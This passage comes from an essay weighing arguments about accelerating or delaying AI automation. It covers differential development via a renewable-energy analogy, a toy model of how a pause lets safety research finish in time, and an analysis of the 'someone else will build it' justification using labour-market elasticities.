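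Drago argues against Mechanize using the idea of differential development, with renewable energy as his main example. Fossil fuels once had no good substitute. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power before they were competitive, and their prices fell as manufacturers gained experience. For example, if each doubling of total production cuts the price by 20%, three doublings cut it almost in half. A subsidy that makes those doublings happen sooner lowers the price for all later buyers.

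This is the same process that stalled in nuclear power, and it exposes a weakness in the Mechanize rule. Even if a technology has no good substitute now, people can create one. Drago hopes to do so with AI that helps individuals do their jobs. He argues that these tools would have more buyers than automation sold to companies, so their makers would get feedback faster. But he thinks the makers need to start while most people still earn enough to be valuable customers.

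Drago may be too optimistic. Solar and coal plants sell the same electricity, but an AI assistant, unlike full automation, still needs a worker's time. An assistant that gets better at a job may also be close to doing it alone, so investing in assistants could speed up the replacement of workers. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI for individuals, so he has a commercial interest in this approach, as Mechanize does in automation. He admits he can't guarantee it will work.

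Drago also claims that a few choices, such as Google's publication of the transformer and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, brought general AI decades closer. The histories of the breakthroughs suggest a speedup of a year or two from the transformer and about the same from GPT-3, so "decades" is hard to defend. His argument doesn't depend on that figure, since a gap of a few years between two technologies can matter. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), a peer-reviewed study, is more cautious. The approach requires people to foresee a technology's effects and to be able to change its timing relative to others, and the study concludes only that both are "sometimes viable".

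### When three more years are enough

A simple example shows how delay can matter even if the destination is certain. Suppose advanced AI will arrive in six years, and researchers need nine years at their present pace to learn how to make it safe. They finish in time if

9/r ≤ 6 + d

where r is the speed of safety work compared with today, and d is the number of years by which people delay advanced AI. At today's speed, the delay has to be three years. If safety work goes 20% faster, a year and a half is enough, and if it goes 50% faster, no delay is needed. The same AI arrives in every case, but only in some of them does anyone know how to control it.

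The timing of the delay also matters. Suppose the last two years of safety work require systems close to advanced AI, and that without a pause these systems appear a year before it. If developers pause for three years now, those systems arrive in year eight and advanced AI in year nine, but the safety work ends in year ten. If developers instead pause for three years once the systems exist, in year five, researchers finish the first seven years of work in year seven and the rest in year nine, just as advanced AI arrives.

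By this measure, Anthropic's six-week pause would provide about 4% of the extra time needed, and Amodei's "extra year or two" would provide between a third and two thirds. The nine-year figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. If safety work needed fifty years, or only three, a two-year delay would not change whether it was finished in time.

Barnett and colleagues expect automation to bring medical cures and great wealth, so delaying it would also deprive people who die waiting of those benefits. Keller takes this seriously but still thinks that how automation comes about matters. He compares AI with the end of British rule, which he believes was inevitable. Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while the end of the Raj displaced millions of Indians and killed hundreds of thousands. Different conditions in those countries explain some of the contrast,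 but the outcomes were still very different for the people who lived through them.

### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

Many people who work on AI justify their work much as Barnett and colleagues do, by arguing that refusing would achieve nothing because someone else would do the same work. This argument holds only if the replacement would do all of the work, at the same time and in the same way.

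Replacement is often incomplete, because the person who takes an empty post usually leaves another one. If an engineer refuses a job at one laboratory and it hires from a second, the second has to hire from a third. The vacancy disappears only when somebody enters the field or an employer gives up on filling it. In a simple model of the labour market, one refusal reduces the number of people doing the work by

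Eᴅ / (Eᴅ + Eꜱ)

where Eᴅ and Eꜱ measure how strongly employers' demand and the supply of workers respond to pay. If the supply can't grow, the field loses a whole worker. If supply and demand respond equally, it loses half a worker on average, and if supply responds nine times as strongly, a tenth.

Drago thinks top researchers are very scarce, and mentions that Meta reportedly had to add $500 million to a billion-dollar offer to hire one. The offer shows that Meta thought the researcher was hard to replace, but not that the field would have been much slower without him, because a company may pay that much to be a few months ahead of its rivals.

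If others would eventually do all the work that a laboratory refuses to do, refusing only delays the outcome. A week's delay has little value, but a year's could matter a good deal in the safety example. The length of the delay depends on who else refuses. Each of three leading laboratories can truthfully claim that the other two would carry on without it, but if all three stopped, none of them could still use that claim as a defense.

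If the replacement would behave differently, the argument can count for or against taking part. A developer may do good by taking a place that a more reckless one would have filled, but does harm if it displaces a more careful one. Anyone who joins the race in order to behave better has to believe that competition leaves room for better behaviour, and if it does, the outcome isn't fixed. They also have to consider that another strong competitor may push the rest to hurry.

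These conditions concern what a refusal would change, which is not quite the same as who is to blame. The Stanford psychologists Wu and Gerstenberg find in *If not me, then who?* that people's judgments of responsibility depend partly on how easily someone else could have taken a person's place. That may help explain the argument's appeal, but it doesn't show that the judgments are correct. Drago insists that people remain responsible for their choices whatever the incentives, and Keller objects to developers who describe themselves as "innocent agents of gravity".

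A replaceable developer can also claim less credit. If Mechanize changed nothing about when or how automation arrived, it would deserve no credit for earlier cures. Yet Barnett and colleagues want to accelerate automation because they think its benefits are great. If their work brings the benefits forward, it also brings the harms forward and leaves everyone else less time to prepare.
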